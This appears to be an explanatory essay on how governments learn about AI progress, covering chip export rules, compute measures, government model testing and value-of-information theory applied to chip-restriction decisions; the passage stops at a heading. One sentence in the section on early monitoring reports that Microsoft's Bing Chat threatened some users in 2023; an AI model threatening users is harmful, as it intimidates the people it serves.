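# How information about AI progress shapes government decisions on compute and capabilities

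## What do governments try to learn about AI development?

Frontier AI usually means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, whether or not their developers have released them. Governments make two main kinds of decision about it. The first concerns compute controls, which are rules that limit who may buy, own or rent advanced AI chips, or that attach obligations to large amounts of computing power. The second concerns capability programmes, which are governments' own efforts to build, fund or speed up advanced AI. Officials often make these decisions with limited knowledge of how far AI has advanced, both in rival countries and in companies under their own jurisdiction.

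In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, relaxed its policy on sales of Nvidia's H200, a powerful AI chip, to China. BIS had presumed that it would refuse a licence for these sales. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced that presumption with case-by-case review. President Trump had announced the change on 8 December 2025, with a 25 per cent fee for the US government, according to the legal news service JD Supra.

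China runs a large AI capability programme. RAND's *Full Stack* (2025) describes an $8.2 billion state-led fund for AI start-ups, a national network to pool computing resources from public and private data centres, and AI laboratories backed by local governments. In the United States, The Cipher Brief reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed a military AI strategy in January 2026 on the premise that moving too slowly had become riskier than moving imperfectly. Whether that premise is right depends partly on how fast others are moving, so governments need to find that out.

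### Compute and its units

Developers make AI systems from data, algorithms and compute, the computing power used to train or run them. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) explain why governments use compute to control AI systems. People can copy data and algorithms at almost no cost, and nobody can recall a research paper once others have downloaded it. A chip is a physical object, and two companies cannot both use its full capacity at the same time. Large numbers of chips are also hard to hide because they use so much electricity. A cluster of 20,000 Nvidia H100s draws more than 25 megawatts, excluding cooling and networking.

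Few firms can make such chips. In 2020 the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC had about 90 per cent of the contract market for the most advanced ones, and it depends on lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds. Nvidia had over 90 per cent of the market for designing data-centre graphics processors, the main type of AI chip. These figures are several years old and may have changed. Because the supply chain is still narrow, a rule that binds a handful of companies can affect buyers all over the world.

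This matters largely because compute affects capability. Sastry and colleagues estimate that the compute used to train notable AI systems grew by a factor of 350 million over 13 years, doubling roughly every six months. Developers paid for this growth because larger training runs reliably produced better models. The link is imperfect, since some specialised systems perform well with little compute and better algorithms get more out of the same chips.

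The basic unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is one arithmetic operation. The size of a training run is its total number of FLOP, while the speed of a chip is a number of FLOP per second. The two are related by a simple product:

training compute = number of chips × peak FLOP per second of each × seconds of running × share of the peak that the chips actually reach

An H200 chip has a peak speed of about 990 trillion FLOP per second with 16-bit numbers. If a developer runs 10,000 of them for 100 days at 40 per cent of that peak, the run uses about 3.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. To calculate the same figure, an outsider who has counted the chips still has to know or guess their peak speed, how long they ran and what percentage of the peak they reached.

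US export rules use a different measure for a single chip, total processing performance (TPP). This is essentially the chip's peak rate, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. The data-centre firm Introl, in *BIS Reverses Course*, calculates the H200's TPP as 989.5 × 16 = 15,832. AMD's MI325X has a TPP of 20,800, just under the ceiling of 21,000 that BIS set in January 2026 for case-by-case review. Multiplying by bit length keeps the score roughly stable whichever precision the manufacturer quotes, since a chip typically does 8-bit operations about twice as fast as 16-bit ones. BIS introduced TPP to replace an older calculation. A legal commentary on vLex lists TPP thresholds of 4,800, 2,400 and 1,600, the lower two combined with a measure of performance per area of chip. TPP leaves out memory, which can hold a fast chip back, so the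 January rule also sets a ceiling on memory bandwidth.

Aggregate compute is the number of chips a country or company has, multiplied by the performance of each. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) used a version of this measure in a February 2025 regulation text, *License Exception Low Processing Performance (LPP)*, which let exporters send a single buyer up to 26.9 million units of total processing performance (TPP) a year without an individual licence, equal to about 1,700 H200s. "Low" refers to the yearly total per buyer, and even chips in the most powerful controlled category were eligible.

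### Four things a government may want to know

The most concrete thing governments try to learn is how much compute an actor has. Chipmakers know what they have sold, and data-centre owners know what they run and who rents it. Buyers have reason to hide chips obtained through diversion, the movement of exported chips to a user or place that the export rules forbid. Lawful owners keep quiet too, because the size of a cluster gives competitors an idea of what its owner is planning. A cloud company courting investors has reason to exaggerate, as does a state that wants its rivals to believe export controls have failed. The owner of the chips is also often not the user, because most AI developers rent. Through remote access, the use of chips in another country's data centre over a network, a company can train a model on chips that never enter its own country.

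The engineers who build a model know best how capable it is, and even they may be unsure. A developer selling a product will publish its best scores, but one that fears regulation or wants to keep a lead quiet may say little about its unreleased models. Estimates of China's position show the difficulty. The Cipher Brief cites assessments that Chinese open models trail the best American systems by three to six months, and an estimate nearer seven months from the research organisation Epoch AI. Carlos Perez of the security firm TrustedSec told the same outlet that China also operates models that are not publicly available, so the true gap could be smaller or larger. Even a correct figure would not settle how the two countries compare militarily, since armed forces need years to absorb a technology of this kind.

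Governments also have difficulty finding common units for AI progress. In Stanford HAI's *How Do Governments Track and Understand AI?* (2020), Jack Clark, then at OpenAI, compared the field to a car industry without horsepower, in which every manufacturer rates its engines on its own scale. There are more standard tests now, but developers can still choose which ones to publicise. Policymakers also receive conflicting figures on investment. In the same discussion, Ray Perrault of the research institute SRI International pointed out that people who want more public money for AI may pick numbers that show underinvestment, while others pick numbers that show the reverse.

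Intentions are even harder to learn, because a few leaders hold them and can conceal or change them, and may not have settled them yet. Public statements are of limited help, because a state may exaggerate its ambitions to attract talent and capital, or understate them to avoid provoking controls. According to The Cipher Brief, US intelligence agencies judged in their March 2026 threat assessment that Beijing aims to displace the United States as the global AI leader by 2030. RAND also reports that China aims to lead the world by 2030, but adds that discussion in Beijing is mostly about industry and economic growth, and less about a race to artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people across most kinds of work. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* similarly argues that chip shortages and state policy have pushed Chinese developers to compete along other lines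 of progress. An American official could accept all three accounts and still not know whether China would start a crash programme to build the most powerful system possible.

Finally, a government may want to know how fast an actor is advancing. This requires a series of measurements made in the same way, which is difficult because both the tests and the systems change quickly. Researchers can extend past trends in compute and use scaling laws, which describe the regular relation between the resources put into a model and its average error. Sastry and colleagues caution that these laws predict average error better than they predict any particular skill, which can appear suddenly. Developers also have information that outside trends don't include, such as the size of the next training run, the results of failed experiments, and the degree of AI R&D automation, which is the share of AI research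 and engineering that AI systems do themselves. But a company has reason to describe its progress as rapid when it is raising money, and may prefer to describe it as slower to a legislature that is considering a licensing law.

### Where the information comes from

Monitoring here means the ongoing collection of information on AI development by any lawful or secret means. Intelligence is the monitoring that state agencies do against the wishes of those they watch, together with the assessments these agencies write. Information channels differ considerably in how accurate they are and whom they reach.

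Company reports are governments' most direct source of information about AI development. A US executive order of October 2023, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, required companies to report the location and computing power of their large computing clusters. Various laws now require companies to report other information. These reports take governments little effort to collect and contain details that nobody else has, but the companies writing them also have the most reason to slant them.

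Government testing reduces that dependence. In the United States, this testing is done by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It has been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) under a presidential order on terminology, which Tom's Hardware covers in *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'*, but its published assessments carry the older name. According to NIST's page on the centre, its tasks are to lead unclassified evaluations of dangerous capabilities, assess both American and adversary systems, and work with the intelligence agencies on methods. The centre depends on voluntary agreements for access to American models, and *CAISI expands frontier AI testing with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI*, from Digital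 Watch, reports new agreements that provide for tests before release. It needs no agreement to test foreign models that are open-weight, meaning that the developer publishes the trained parameters and anyone can run them. NIST records that CAISI tested one such model, the Chinese DeepSeek V4 Pro, in April 2026. Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) also tests advanced models, some of them before release.

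Governments learn about AI chip sales from export licence applications. According to a copy of the US regulations on CustomsMobile, applicants who want to export controlled AI chips must submit a purchase order and the total processing performance (TPP) of the goods. For H200-class chips going to China, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) also asks how many units of the product American customers have received, since shipments to China and Macau may not exceed half that number. It also requires a list of remote users in China, Russia and six other places, and a test of the chips by an independent American laboratory. Applications cover only the sellers who seek a licence, so they leave out smugglers however strict the control is. BIS expects about 100 more applications a year now that it no longer presumes refusal, so in this case a looser control may bring in more information than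 a strict one did.

Satellite images and power data can help governments locate large data centres. A large data centre can cover the area of several football fields, and it needs permits, cooling plant and a heavy electricity supply. Analysts can find most of these buildings in satellite images, though Sastry and colleagues warn that an owner could put one underground or inside another industrial site. The images do not show what the machines inside are computing.

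Open sources include research papers, company accounts, published models and the press. Companies rarely state exactly how much compute they used for a new model, but governments can usually tell from these sources which companies have a lot of compute.

In principle, espionage is how governments can learn what nobody will disclose, such as an unreleased model's results or a leader's plans. They can recruit insiders or intercept communications, but this is slow and risky, and outsiders can rarely check the findings. States also spy to copy a technology rather than to judge how far a rival has got. *US hearing warns Chinese economic espionage now targets AI* (Magnier, 2026) describes a US congressional hearing in June 2026 that was mainly about stealing technology to copy it.

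In the United States, the Director of National Intelligence oversees the intelligence agencies and presents their joint view to the president and Congress. In March 2026, Tulsi Gabbard, then the director, told lawmakers that the agencies considered China the most capable competitor in AI, according to IANS's *Global rivalry, AI, and missiles reshape threat landscape*. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reports that Clayton, her successor, now also heads a new federal AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force.

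### Three ways in which information fails

A government that decides badly about AI may have lacked a fact, misunderstood one, or left it in the wrong office.

The simplest case is missing information, which nobody in the government has. Judging by the public record, the capabilities of unreleased Chinese models largely fall into this category. The remedy is to collect more of the information, if it can be collected at all.

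Officials misread information when they have the relevant material but draw the wrong conclusion from it. They may take a company's boast at face value, or treat a released model's score as the limit of what its developer can do. They can also misread satellite photographs. Most large data centres contain general-purpose machines, so an analyst who counts every big new building as AI capacity will get a country's total compute wrong, even with good photographs. Someone who knows what data centres are usually for, or a second source that could contradict the photographs, would help correct this error, but more photographs would not.

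In other cases, one part of the government has the information and understands it, but it never reaches the person deciding. Secrecy rules, rivalry between departments or lack of time can cause this. *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (CNA, October 2026) relayed a report by the news site The Information that three senior CAISI officials would move to the White House. An unnamed White House official blamed coordination problems with the Commerce Department and wanted CAISI's leadership closer to where the White House makes its AI decisions. This suggests that people in the White House thought the distance was a problem, but it is only one side's explanation and does not establish that any particular finding failed to reach them.

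Outsiders often cannot tell which failure occurred, because the public sees the decision but rarely the briefing papers. They can also easily blame poor information when the information was good. A president who has read and understood an accurate assessment of a rival's chips may still approve a sale for revenue or diplomatic reasons. That choice can be criticised, but better monitoring would not have changed it.

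## When is information about AI progress worth its cost?

Monitoring AI costs money and can lose a government the goodwill of the companies it questions. The value of information is the expected improvement in a decision from learning something before making it, averaged over the possible outcomes and weighted by their probabilities. Information is worth gathering when this value outweighs the expense and any loss of goodwill.

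The method comes from statistics and engineering. In *Applied Statistical Decision Theory*, first published in 1961, Raiffa and Schlaifer (2000) looked for practical ways to apply the theory of utility and subjective probability to sampling problems. A subjective probability measures how strongly someone believes something. Governments need subjective probabilities for AI because they have no long record of rivals approaching dangerous capabilities from which to calculate frequencies.

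Ronald Howard, an engineer at Stanford, gave the theory a simple form in his 1966 paper *Information Value Theory* (reprinted in Howard and Matheson 1984). Claude Shannon's earlier theory of communication measured information by probabilities alone. Howard objected that this measure ignores consequences, which also matter to a decision-maker. Under Shannon's measure, news that you have lost all your money in the stock market contains the same information as news that you are having whale steak for supper, if the two are equally likely.

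### How to calculate it

Howard imagined a clairvoyant who offers to reveal an unknown fact to someone before they make a decision. The most that person should pay is the difference between the result they expect with the answer and the result they expect without it. Real sources are less reliable than a clairvoyant, so research into that fact can't be worth more than this amount.

Let s stand for a possible state of the world, p(s) for its probability, a for an action, and L(a, s) for the loss from taking action a in state s. Someone with no further information picks the action with the smallest average loss:

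loss without information = minₐ Σₛ p(s) × L(a, s)

With perfect information they learn s first, and pick the best action for each state:

loss with perfect information = Σₛ p(s) × minₐ L(a, s)

The expected value of perfect information is the first figure minus the second. The two formulas contain the same quantities and differ only in whether the decision-maker chooses before or after learning the state.

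Most information is imperfect. A test gives a result y, which makes some states more likely and others less so:

loss with imperfect information = Σᵧ p(y) × minₐ Σₛ p(s given y) × L(a, s)

The expected value of imperfect information is the loss without information minus this figure. To calculate it one needs the probability of each state given the result, whereas a test's track record gives the probability of each result given the state. The University of Illinois' *ECE 307*, an engineering course, uses the example of an economist who predicts "up" in 80 per cent of the years when the market does rise. An investor wants to know how often the market rises when the economist predicts it, and gets that figure from Bayes' theorem:

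p(s given y) = p(y given s) × p(s) ÷ p(y)

### A decision about chips

Suppose a government must decide whether to restrict sales of AI chips to a rival. The figures here are invented, and the units could be billions of dollars. Restricting costs 20 in lost trade and diplomatic friction, whether or not the rival is close to a dangerous capability. Not restricting costs 100 if the rival is close and nothing if it is not. Officials think there is a 30% chance that it is close.

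Without more information, the expected loss is 0.3 × 100 = 30 if the government doesn't restrict and 20 if it does, so it restricts. It would restrict at any probability above 0.2, where the two losses are equal.

With perfect information, the government would restrict only when the rival is close. Its expected loss would be 0.3 × 20 + 0.7 × 0 = 6, so the information is worth 20 − 6 = 14. Ades, Lu and Claxton (2004), in *Expected Value of Sample Information Calculations in Medical Decision Modeling*, treat this kind of figure as the expected loss from the chance that today's best choice is wrong. Here, restricting is wrong with probability 0.7 and then wastes 20, which also gives 0.7 × 20 = 14.

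Now suppose the government can buy a test that is right 80 per cent of the time, whether or not the rival is close. The test can give the result "close" because the rival is close (0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24) or because the test is wrong about a rival that is not (0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14), so the probability of this result is 0.38. After it, the probability that the rival is close rises from 0.3 to 0.24 ÷ 0.38 = 0.63. The result "not close" has a probability of 0.06 + 0.56 = 0.62, and after it the probability that the rival is close falls to 0.06 ÷ 0.62, or just under 0.10.

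If a test is right 60 per cent of the time, the same steps give a probability of 0.18 ÷ 0.46 = 0.39 after a "close" result and 0.12 ÷ 0.54 = 0.22 after a "not close" result.

| Test | Result | Probability of result | Probability that rival is close | Expected loss if government does not restrict | Best choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 80% right | Close | 0.38 | 0.63 | 63.2 | Restrict (20) |
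| 80% right | Not close | 0.62 | 0.10 | 9.7 | Do not restrict (9.7) |
| 60% right | Close | 0.46 | 0.39 | 39.1 | Restrict (20) |
| 60% right | Not close | 0.54 | 0.22 | 22.2 | Restrict (20) |

With the 80 per cent test, the government's expected loss is 0.38 × 20 + 0.62 × 9.7 = 13.6, so the test is worth 6.4. With the 60 per cent test, the government restricts after either result, so its loss stays at 20 and the test is worth nothing, even though each result changes the probability.

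More generally, if the test is right with probability q and the government follows its result, the expected loss is 44 − 38q. This is below 20 only when q is more than about 0.63. Improving a test from 50 to 63 per cent accuracy therefore brings no benefit, but each further percentage point reduces the expected loss by 0.38. A government that funds a little monitoring and sees that it never affects a decision may be wrong to conclude that monitoring is useless, because more funding might have made it accurate enough to pass this threshold.

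### When information has no decision value

Information can't improve a decision that has already been made. A perfect report on the rival that arrives a week after the chips have shipped does not reduce the government's loss. It may help with the next shipment, but AI changes quickly and the report may be out of date by then. *Economics of Information Systems* (Marschak, 1969) has sections on delay and obsolescence. An agency may do better with a rough assessment before a licensing deadline than with a thorough one after it.

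Information that arrives in time is still worthless if no possible answer would change the decision. In an example from Linköping University lecture notes, a seller who has seen a sample has a 0.79 probability of gaining 50 by selling and a 0.21 probability of losing 200. The expected result of selling is −2.5, compared with zero for not selling. The seller had already decided not to sell, and the sample did not change that decision, so it was worth nothing.

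Whether an answer can change officials' choice depends on what they already believe. In the chip example, perfect information is worth most, 16, when the probability that the rival is close is 0.2 and the government's options look equally good. Its value falls as officials become surer either way. An imperfect test loses its value sooner. The 80 per cent test is useful only if officials start with a probability between about 0.06 and 0.5. Someone who is already 60 per cent sure that the rival is close would restrict even after a reassuring result.

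A government may also lack the power to act, either because it has no legal authority over the chips or because the rival has another supplier. In the example, a government without that power has an expected loss of 30 whether or not it has information, so information alone is worth nothing. Authority alone reduces the loss to 20, a gain of 10, while authority and information together reduce it to 6, a gain of 24. An agency that treats a monitoring budget and new legal powers as substitutes will undervalue both.

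### Which facts, and how precisely?

Howard's example shows that the value of learning a fact depends on more than how uncertain it is. A company is bidding for a contract without knowing what the work will cost or what its competitors' lowest bid will be. The cost is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and the lowest competing bid is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 2. The company wins the contract if it bids lowest, and its profit is then its bid minus its cost.

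In Howard's bidding example, the company's best bid without further information is 1.25, and its expected profit is 27/96. Learning its own cost in advance raises that profit by only 1/96, while learning the competitors' lowest bid doubles it, adding 27/96. The range of uncertainty about the competitors' bid is only twice as wide as the range for the cost, but learning the bid is worth 27 times as much because the company can use it to control whether it wins. Knowing its own cost only stops the company from taking unprofitable work.

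Learning both facts is worth 29/96, slightly more than the sum of their separate values. Facts about AI can also be worth more together than separately. Knowing how many chips a rival has, or how well it uses them, may be of little use to a government unless it knows both. Officials who judge each monitoring project separately could therefore reject two that would be worth funding together.

Governments also have to decide how precise their information needs to be. *A Value for Information*, an article by Oldham that the US Central Intelligence Agency released in 1996, studied this question for nuclear forces. Oldham simulated a war in which the American planner was wrong about the Soviet force, for example by miscounting its missiles by 40 per cent. He then compared the damage to the United States with the damage when the planner knew the truth. In one set of simulations, the planner gained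 nothing from locating Soviet missile sites to better than about 1,500 feet on average, and Oldham concluded that the United States should not pay for greater accuracy, however cheap it was. But how much precision was useful depended on what the planner could do with it. When Oldham assumed much smaller but more accurate American weapons and much tougher Soviet sites, the threshold fell to about 300 feet.

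Export rules work in a similar way. If a government would tighten its controls once a rival had a million advanced chips, it needs to know whether the rival has reached a million. An estimate of two to three million is good enough, because narrowing it would not affect the decision. An estimate of 0.8 to 1.2 million has a much smaller error, but the government still would not know whether to tighten its controls.

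Accuracy can also matter more than quantity. In the chip example, ten tests that are each right 60 per cent of the time and have independent errors are worth about 4.9 together, less than the 6.4 from a single test that is right 80 per cent of the time. Assuming independence is also generous, because analysts may share a source. If ten analysts all rely on the same leaked sales figure and it is wrong, they will all be wrong.

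Linköping University's notes define the net gain from a sample as its value minus its cost, with both in the same unit. Using the same unit is difficult when the loss is war damage, or a rival with dangerous AI. Oldham asked how much extra military force would reduce the damage by as much as the better information did, and used the price of that force as the information's dollar value. An AI agency could similarly ask what it would cost to get the same protection from, say, stronger cyber defences. The comparison would be much less reliable than Oldham's, because he could estimate damage from weapons tests and the Second World War, and nobody has comparable data on what advanced AI would do in a rival's hands. For AI, the calculation is probably more useful for finding which assumptions a decision depends on than for setting a budget.

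### Can free information do harm?

In *Comparison of Experiments* (1951), the statistician David Blackwell used "experiment" for any source of information whose results depend probabilistically on the true state of the world. One experiment is more informative than another if someone who has the first can do at least as well in every decision problem as someone who has the second.

He connected this to a condition that is easier to check. Suppose someone who doesn't know the true state can reproduce the results of experiment B by adding random noise to the results of experiment A. B is then called a garbling of A, the standard term used in QuantEcon's online lecture *Blackwell's Theorem on Comparing Experiments*. The 60 per cent test is a garbling of the 80 per cent test, because anyone with the better test can imitate the worse one by reversing one result in three at random. Blackwell proved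 that if B is a garbling of A, then A is more informative. In 1951 he could prove the converse only for problems with two possible states. By 1953 others had proved the general result for experiments with finitely many outcomes. *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments* (Blackwell, 1953) gave a new proof without that limit.

The theorem leaves many pairs of sources unranked. When there are two states, the comparison depends on how often each source misses a real danger and how often it raises a false alarm. Suppose a sensitive test detects 95 per cent of rivals that are close but gives false alarms for 35 per cent of those that are not. A cautious test detects only 65 per cent, with false alarms for 5 per cent. Neither is a garbling of the other. When restricting chips costs 20, the sensitive test is worth 7.9 and the cautious one 4.9. If restricting cost 60, the government would not restrict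 without a test, and the sensitive test would be worth nothing because even an alarm would not justify restricting. The cautious test would be worth 5.7. An agency therefore can't say which test is better until it knows what decision the test will inform and how much each kind of mistake would cost.

A blank report is a garbling of any report, because discarding a report's contents produces a blank one. By Blackwell's result, a single decision-maker who can ignore information is never worse off, on average, for having more of it at no cost, since they can always decide as they would have without it.

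The theorem supports collecting everything only under assumptions that often do not hold for governments. It assumes that learning about the world does not change it. But a rival government may discover that it is being watched, or notice a change of policy, and react. The information can then leave both sides worse off.

The theorem also assumes that the decision-maker knows how reliable the source is. Suppose officials believe that their test is right 80 per cent of the time when it is right only 60 per cent of the time. They will stop restricting after a "not close" result, and their expected loss will be 44 − 38 × 0.6 = 21.2, compared with 20 if they had no test. The harm is fairly small here, and it takes a serious misjudgement to cause it. If the test were right 70 per cent of the time, officials who overrated it would still have an expected loss 2.6 lower than with no test. If it were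 no better than a coin toss, their expected loss would rise to 25.

Officials also can't always ignore information safely. A minister may receive a written warning about a rival's AI programme and find the warning unconvincing. But the minister knows that if it turns out to be right, an inquiry may later find it, and so may restrict chips to avoid blame. A private decision-maker who found the same warning unconvincing could ignore it.

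Finally, different parts of a government may weigh the same decision differently. Suppose that the commerce ministry puts the cost of restricting chips at 60, while the defence ministry puts it at 20. At a probability of 0.3, they disagree about what to do. The 80 per cent test can end the dispute, because both ministries then prefer the same choice, whichever result it gives. After the 60 per cent test, they still disagree. If one ministry runs the test, it may also pass on only the results that support its position. Blackwell's theorem does not determine whether more information helps in such cases, because there is no single set of losses to minimise.

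### When should a government wait to learn more?

A government can often postpone a decision instead of paying for an answer now. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) studies this choice for natural land. A developer can build on a valley today or next year, but nobody can restore the valley afterwards. *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher, 1997) restates the model with two periods. The owner chooses whether to develop the land in the first period, then learns what it is worth in each use. If the land is still undeveloped, the owner chooses again in the second period.

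Let B(0, θ) be the second-period benefit from preserved land and B(1, θ) the benefit from developed land, where θ is the fact that the owner does not yet know. E means the average over the possible values of θ. For an owner who preserves the land in the first period, the value of being able to learn before choosing again is:

option value = E[max{B(0, θ), B(1, θ)}] − max{E[B(0, θ)], E[B(1, θ)]}

This value comes from the same change of order as the value of perfect information, and it is never negative. An analyst who replaces θ with its average from the start leaves this value out, which makes development look better than it is. Fisher admits that he and generations of other analysts have made this mistake.

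Chip sales are similar, because a government can lift a restriction later but can't recall exported chips. Suppose that officials now put the probability that the rival is close at only 0.15. Restricting sales causes a loss of 10 in each of two periods, and at the end of the first the government will learn whether the rival is close. Selling now has an expected loss of 0.15 × 100 = 15, while restricting in both periods has a loss of 20, so selling is better if the government must decide once and for all. But it could instead restrict for one period and continue only if the rival is close. That has an expected loss of 10 + 0.15 × 10 = 11.5, so the government should wait before deciding whether to sell.

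Economists have two ways of measuring the benefit of waiting. Fisher argued that they are equivalent, but Traeger (2014) distinguishes them in *On option values in environmental and resource economics*. The first is the value of learning to a government that has already decided to wait (20 − 11.5 = 8.5). The second is the net advantage of waiting over committing now (15 − 11.5 = 3.5). In this case, the government should spend at most 3.5 on monitoring, because with no prospect of learning it would sell and expect to lose 15. If nobody monitors the rival, a government that waits loses 10 and learns nothing, so part of the case for monitoring early is that it makes later delay useful.

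The all-or-nothing choice is a simplification. Hanemann (1989) notes in *Information and the concept of option value* that some conclusions about option value change when development can be partial. Chip sales can be partial too. For example, the January 2026 cap on H200 shipments to China commits the US government to less than an open market would. Chips also wear out and become obsolete, so selling them is less permanent than building a dam.

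Waiting is worth less when delay removes options. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, points out that a policy's costs can be irreversible, as can the harm it is meant to prevent. If American chips are unavailable for a year, Chinese buyers may move to domestic suppliers and not come back. In the example, suppose a one-period restriction might lose the market for good, so that the second 10 is gone even if the rival turns out to be far behind. Waiting is then better than selling only if the chance of losing the market is below about 41 per cent. Above that, the government should sell at once, even though it knows no more about the rival than before.

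Capability programmes raise the same problem. A government that waits to fund a large computing project avoids irreversible spending on something it may not need. But data centres and power supplies take years to build, and a country that starts late may not be able to catch up. The US military AI strategy of January 2026, which treats moving too slowly as the greater risk, in effect assumes that waiting rules out more options than it preserves. That may be true of only some parts of a programme. Securing land and a grid connection, for instance, keeps a large project possible for a small part of its price, while ordering the chips commits most of the money.

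## Should governments monitor AI before they know what they would do with the findings?

The main objection to monitoring AI without a particular decision in mind is that the government wastes money on findings that cannot change any decision. Supporters of early monitoring accept that such findings would be worthless for decisions. But they reply that governments will face decisions nobody can specify yet, and that a government that waits for those decisions before collecting information will be too late.

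That reply works better for some kinds of information than for others. Suppose the chip decision from the previous section has a one in four chance of coming up in the next few years. A test that is right 80 per cent of the time was worth 6.4 to a government facing that decision, so having the test ready is worth about 0.25 × 6.4 = 1.6 today. But if officials could set up the test after the decision came up and still meet the deadline, they would lose nothing by waiting. The case for monitoring with no decision in view therefore rests on information that a government could not get later.

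### What is hard to collect later?

Whittlestone and Clark (2021) proposed in *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* that governments build permanent systems for measuring what AI can do and how people use it. Officials would test commercial products for bias and reliability, track scores on standard tests, count research papers by field and country, and estimate the compute behind notable results. Universities and companies could do some of the work, but governments would set the aims and keep the core data.

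Whittlestone and Clark argue, in part, that officials cannot foresee which facts they will need. Facial recognition and deepfakes surprised governments, although researchers had been working on the underlying techniques for well over a decade. Whittlestone and Clark think records of test scores and papers could have prompted earlier work on bias. This is plausible, but officials would also have had to pick out these two trends from many that had little effect, and the proposal includes no estimate of how many false alarms the monitoring would raise.

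Measuring a trend also requires a starting point. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites estimates that better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given level of capability by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. Over two years, that is a factor of between 9 and 3,600. A government that wants to regulate training runs above a certain size needs to know where in this range the true rate lies, because the rate determines how soon the rule will be out of date. Researchers can test an old model later if its developer published it, but they usually can't if the model never left the company.

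Some information will not exist later unless someone requires companies to record it now. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) gives the example of Bing Chat, a Microsoft chatbot that threatened some of its users in early 2023. Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on its causes. The paper also quotes legal advice that warns companies against writing down dangers, since an opponent's lawyer may use the document in court. The risk that companies will not keep such records seems to be the best reason to start monitoring early.

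Developing staff and legal powers takes time too. Whittlestone and Clark expect the people who run a monitoring system to become advisers to the rest of government. The US Congress passed only 27 bills that became law in 2023, so an agency that discovers it has no power to demand information may wait years to get that power. These delays are a reason to hire people and pass laws early, but they don't justify collecting any particular dataset. An agency could train the same staff on a question that a minister already needs answered.

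Finally, data that a government pays for once can inform several decisions. Gender Shades, a 2018 study of commercial facial recognition by outside researchers, used a dataset and methods that the US standards agency NIST had developed. It found that the systems performed unevenly across genders and skin types, and IBM updated its product in response. NIST then tested more than a hundred systems itself. Figures on compute could similarly inform chip controls, show which companies are likely to build powerful models, and help a science ministry decide how large its research grants must be.

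Monitoring can also have effects when the government makes no decision. A company that must document its risks, and knows that courts or the public may read the documents, has a reason to reduce those risks. Casper and colleagues' argument relies heavily on this effect. The effect depends on outside readers, so it is a stronger argument for publication than for confidential reports to an agency.

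Whittlestone and Clark wanted governments to have a use in mind for the data they collect. They warned that a government might create a "measurement body" with no link to policymakers, and recommended starting with small projects that answer a clear need. In this, they accepted much of the objection that governments should first know what they would do with the findings. They also predicted that, if governments did not adopt their proposal, companies would exploit governments' ignorance, surprises would lead to hurried laws, and private interests would pay for measurements that suited them. These predictions are hard to check because they are loosely worded and governments have since adopted part of the proposal by setting up bodies such as CAISI and UK AISI.

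### Radical optionality

A much more ambitious version of the argument came in April 2026 from the Institute for Law & AI, a research organisation. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) recommends that governments avoid heavy regulation for now while quickly building the ability to regulate well later. It calls for reporting duties, whistleblower protection, government testing of models, better security at AI companies and much more hiring. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 456*, presented this as a third way between regulating and not regulating.

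Winter and Bullock start from four assumptions:

- There is a real possibility that someone will develop transformative AI within ten years, meaning AI that changes society at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did.
- Nobody knows what such systems will be able to do, what benefits and risks they will bring, or how best to manage them.
- A technology with such important military uses will inevitably need some government oversight.
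- Building the capacity for that oversight takes years, so governments can't wait until the technology exists.

In a preview version of the essay, Winter and Bullock listed a fifth premise, that the benefits of transformative AI will probably outweigh its risks. They dropped this premise in the published essay, though they say there that they prefer to assume new technologies usually benefit society in the long run.

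Winter and Bullock conclude from these assumptions that governments should put almost unlimited money, effort and political capital into keeping their options open. They write that even if a measure has a 95 per cent chance of being useless, a 5 per cent chance of some positive effect on the most important invention in history would justify its cost a thousand times over.

The size of the effect matters as well as its probability. Suppose that a good outcome is worth $100 trillion more than a bad one, and that a measure costs $100 million and has a 5 per cent chance of working. To break even, it must raise the probability of the good outcome by 0.002 percentage points when it works, which is easy to believe. To repay its cost a thousand times over, it must raise the probability by two percentage points, which is a lot to expect from a reporting rule. Winter and Bullock do not estimate how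 large the effect would be. Their argument makes many measures look worth funding, but it does not show that all of them would return far more than they cost.

Higher stakes also don't always make information more valuable. In the chip example, suppose the loss from selling chips to a rival that is close to a dangerous capability rises from 100 to 100,000, while restricting sales still costs 20. The government would now restrict sales unless it were almost certain that the rival was far behind. Perfect information would still be worth only 14, because its only benefit would be to spare the government needless restrictions. The 80 per cent test would be worth nothing, because even after a reassuring result, the risk would be too high to sell.

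If the loss from restricting AI also grew a thousandfold, because the country would be giving up huge benefits, the same test would be worth 6,400. So high stakes best justify gathering information when restricting AI and failing to restrict it could both cause large losses. Winter and Bullock seem to think both could, since they doubt that the possible harms of transformative AI outweigh its possible benefits. Someone who expects modest benefits and terrible risks would have more reason to restrict AI now than to pay for more monitoring.

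High stakes also make mistakes more harmful. If a measure is equally likely to raise or lower the odds of a good outcome by the same amount, its expected value before costs is zero, however much is at stake. Winter and Bullock allow for this by limiting their claim to realistic measures that seem likely to do more good than harm, so a great deal depends on judging which measures those are.

### Monitoring and other uses of the same people

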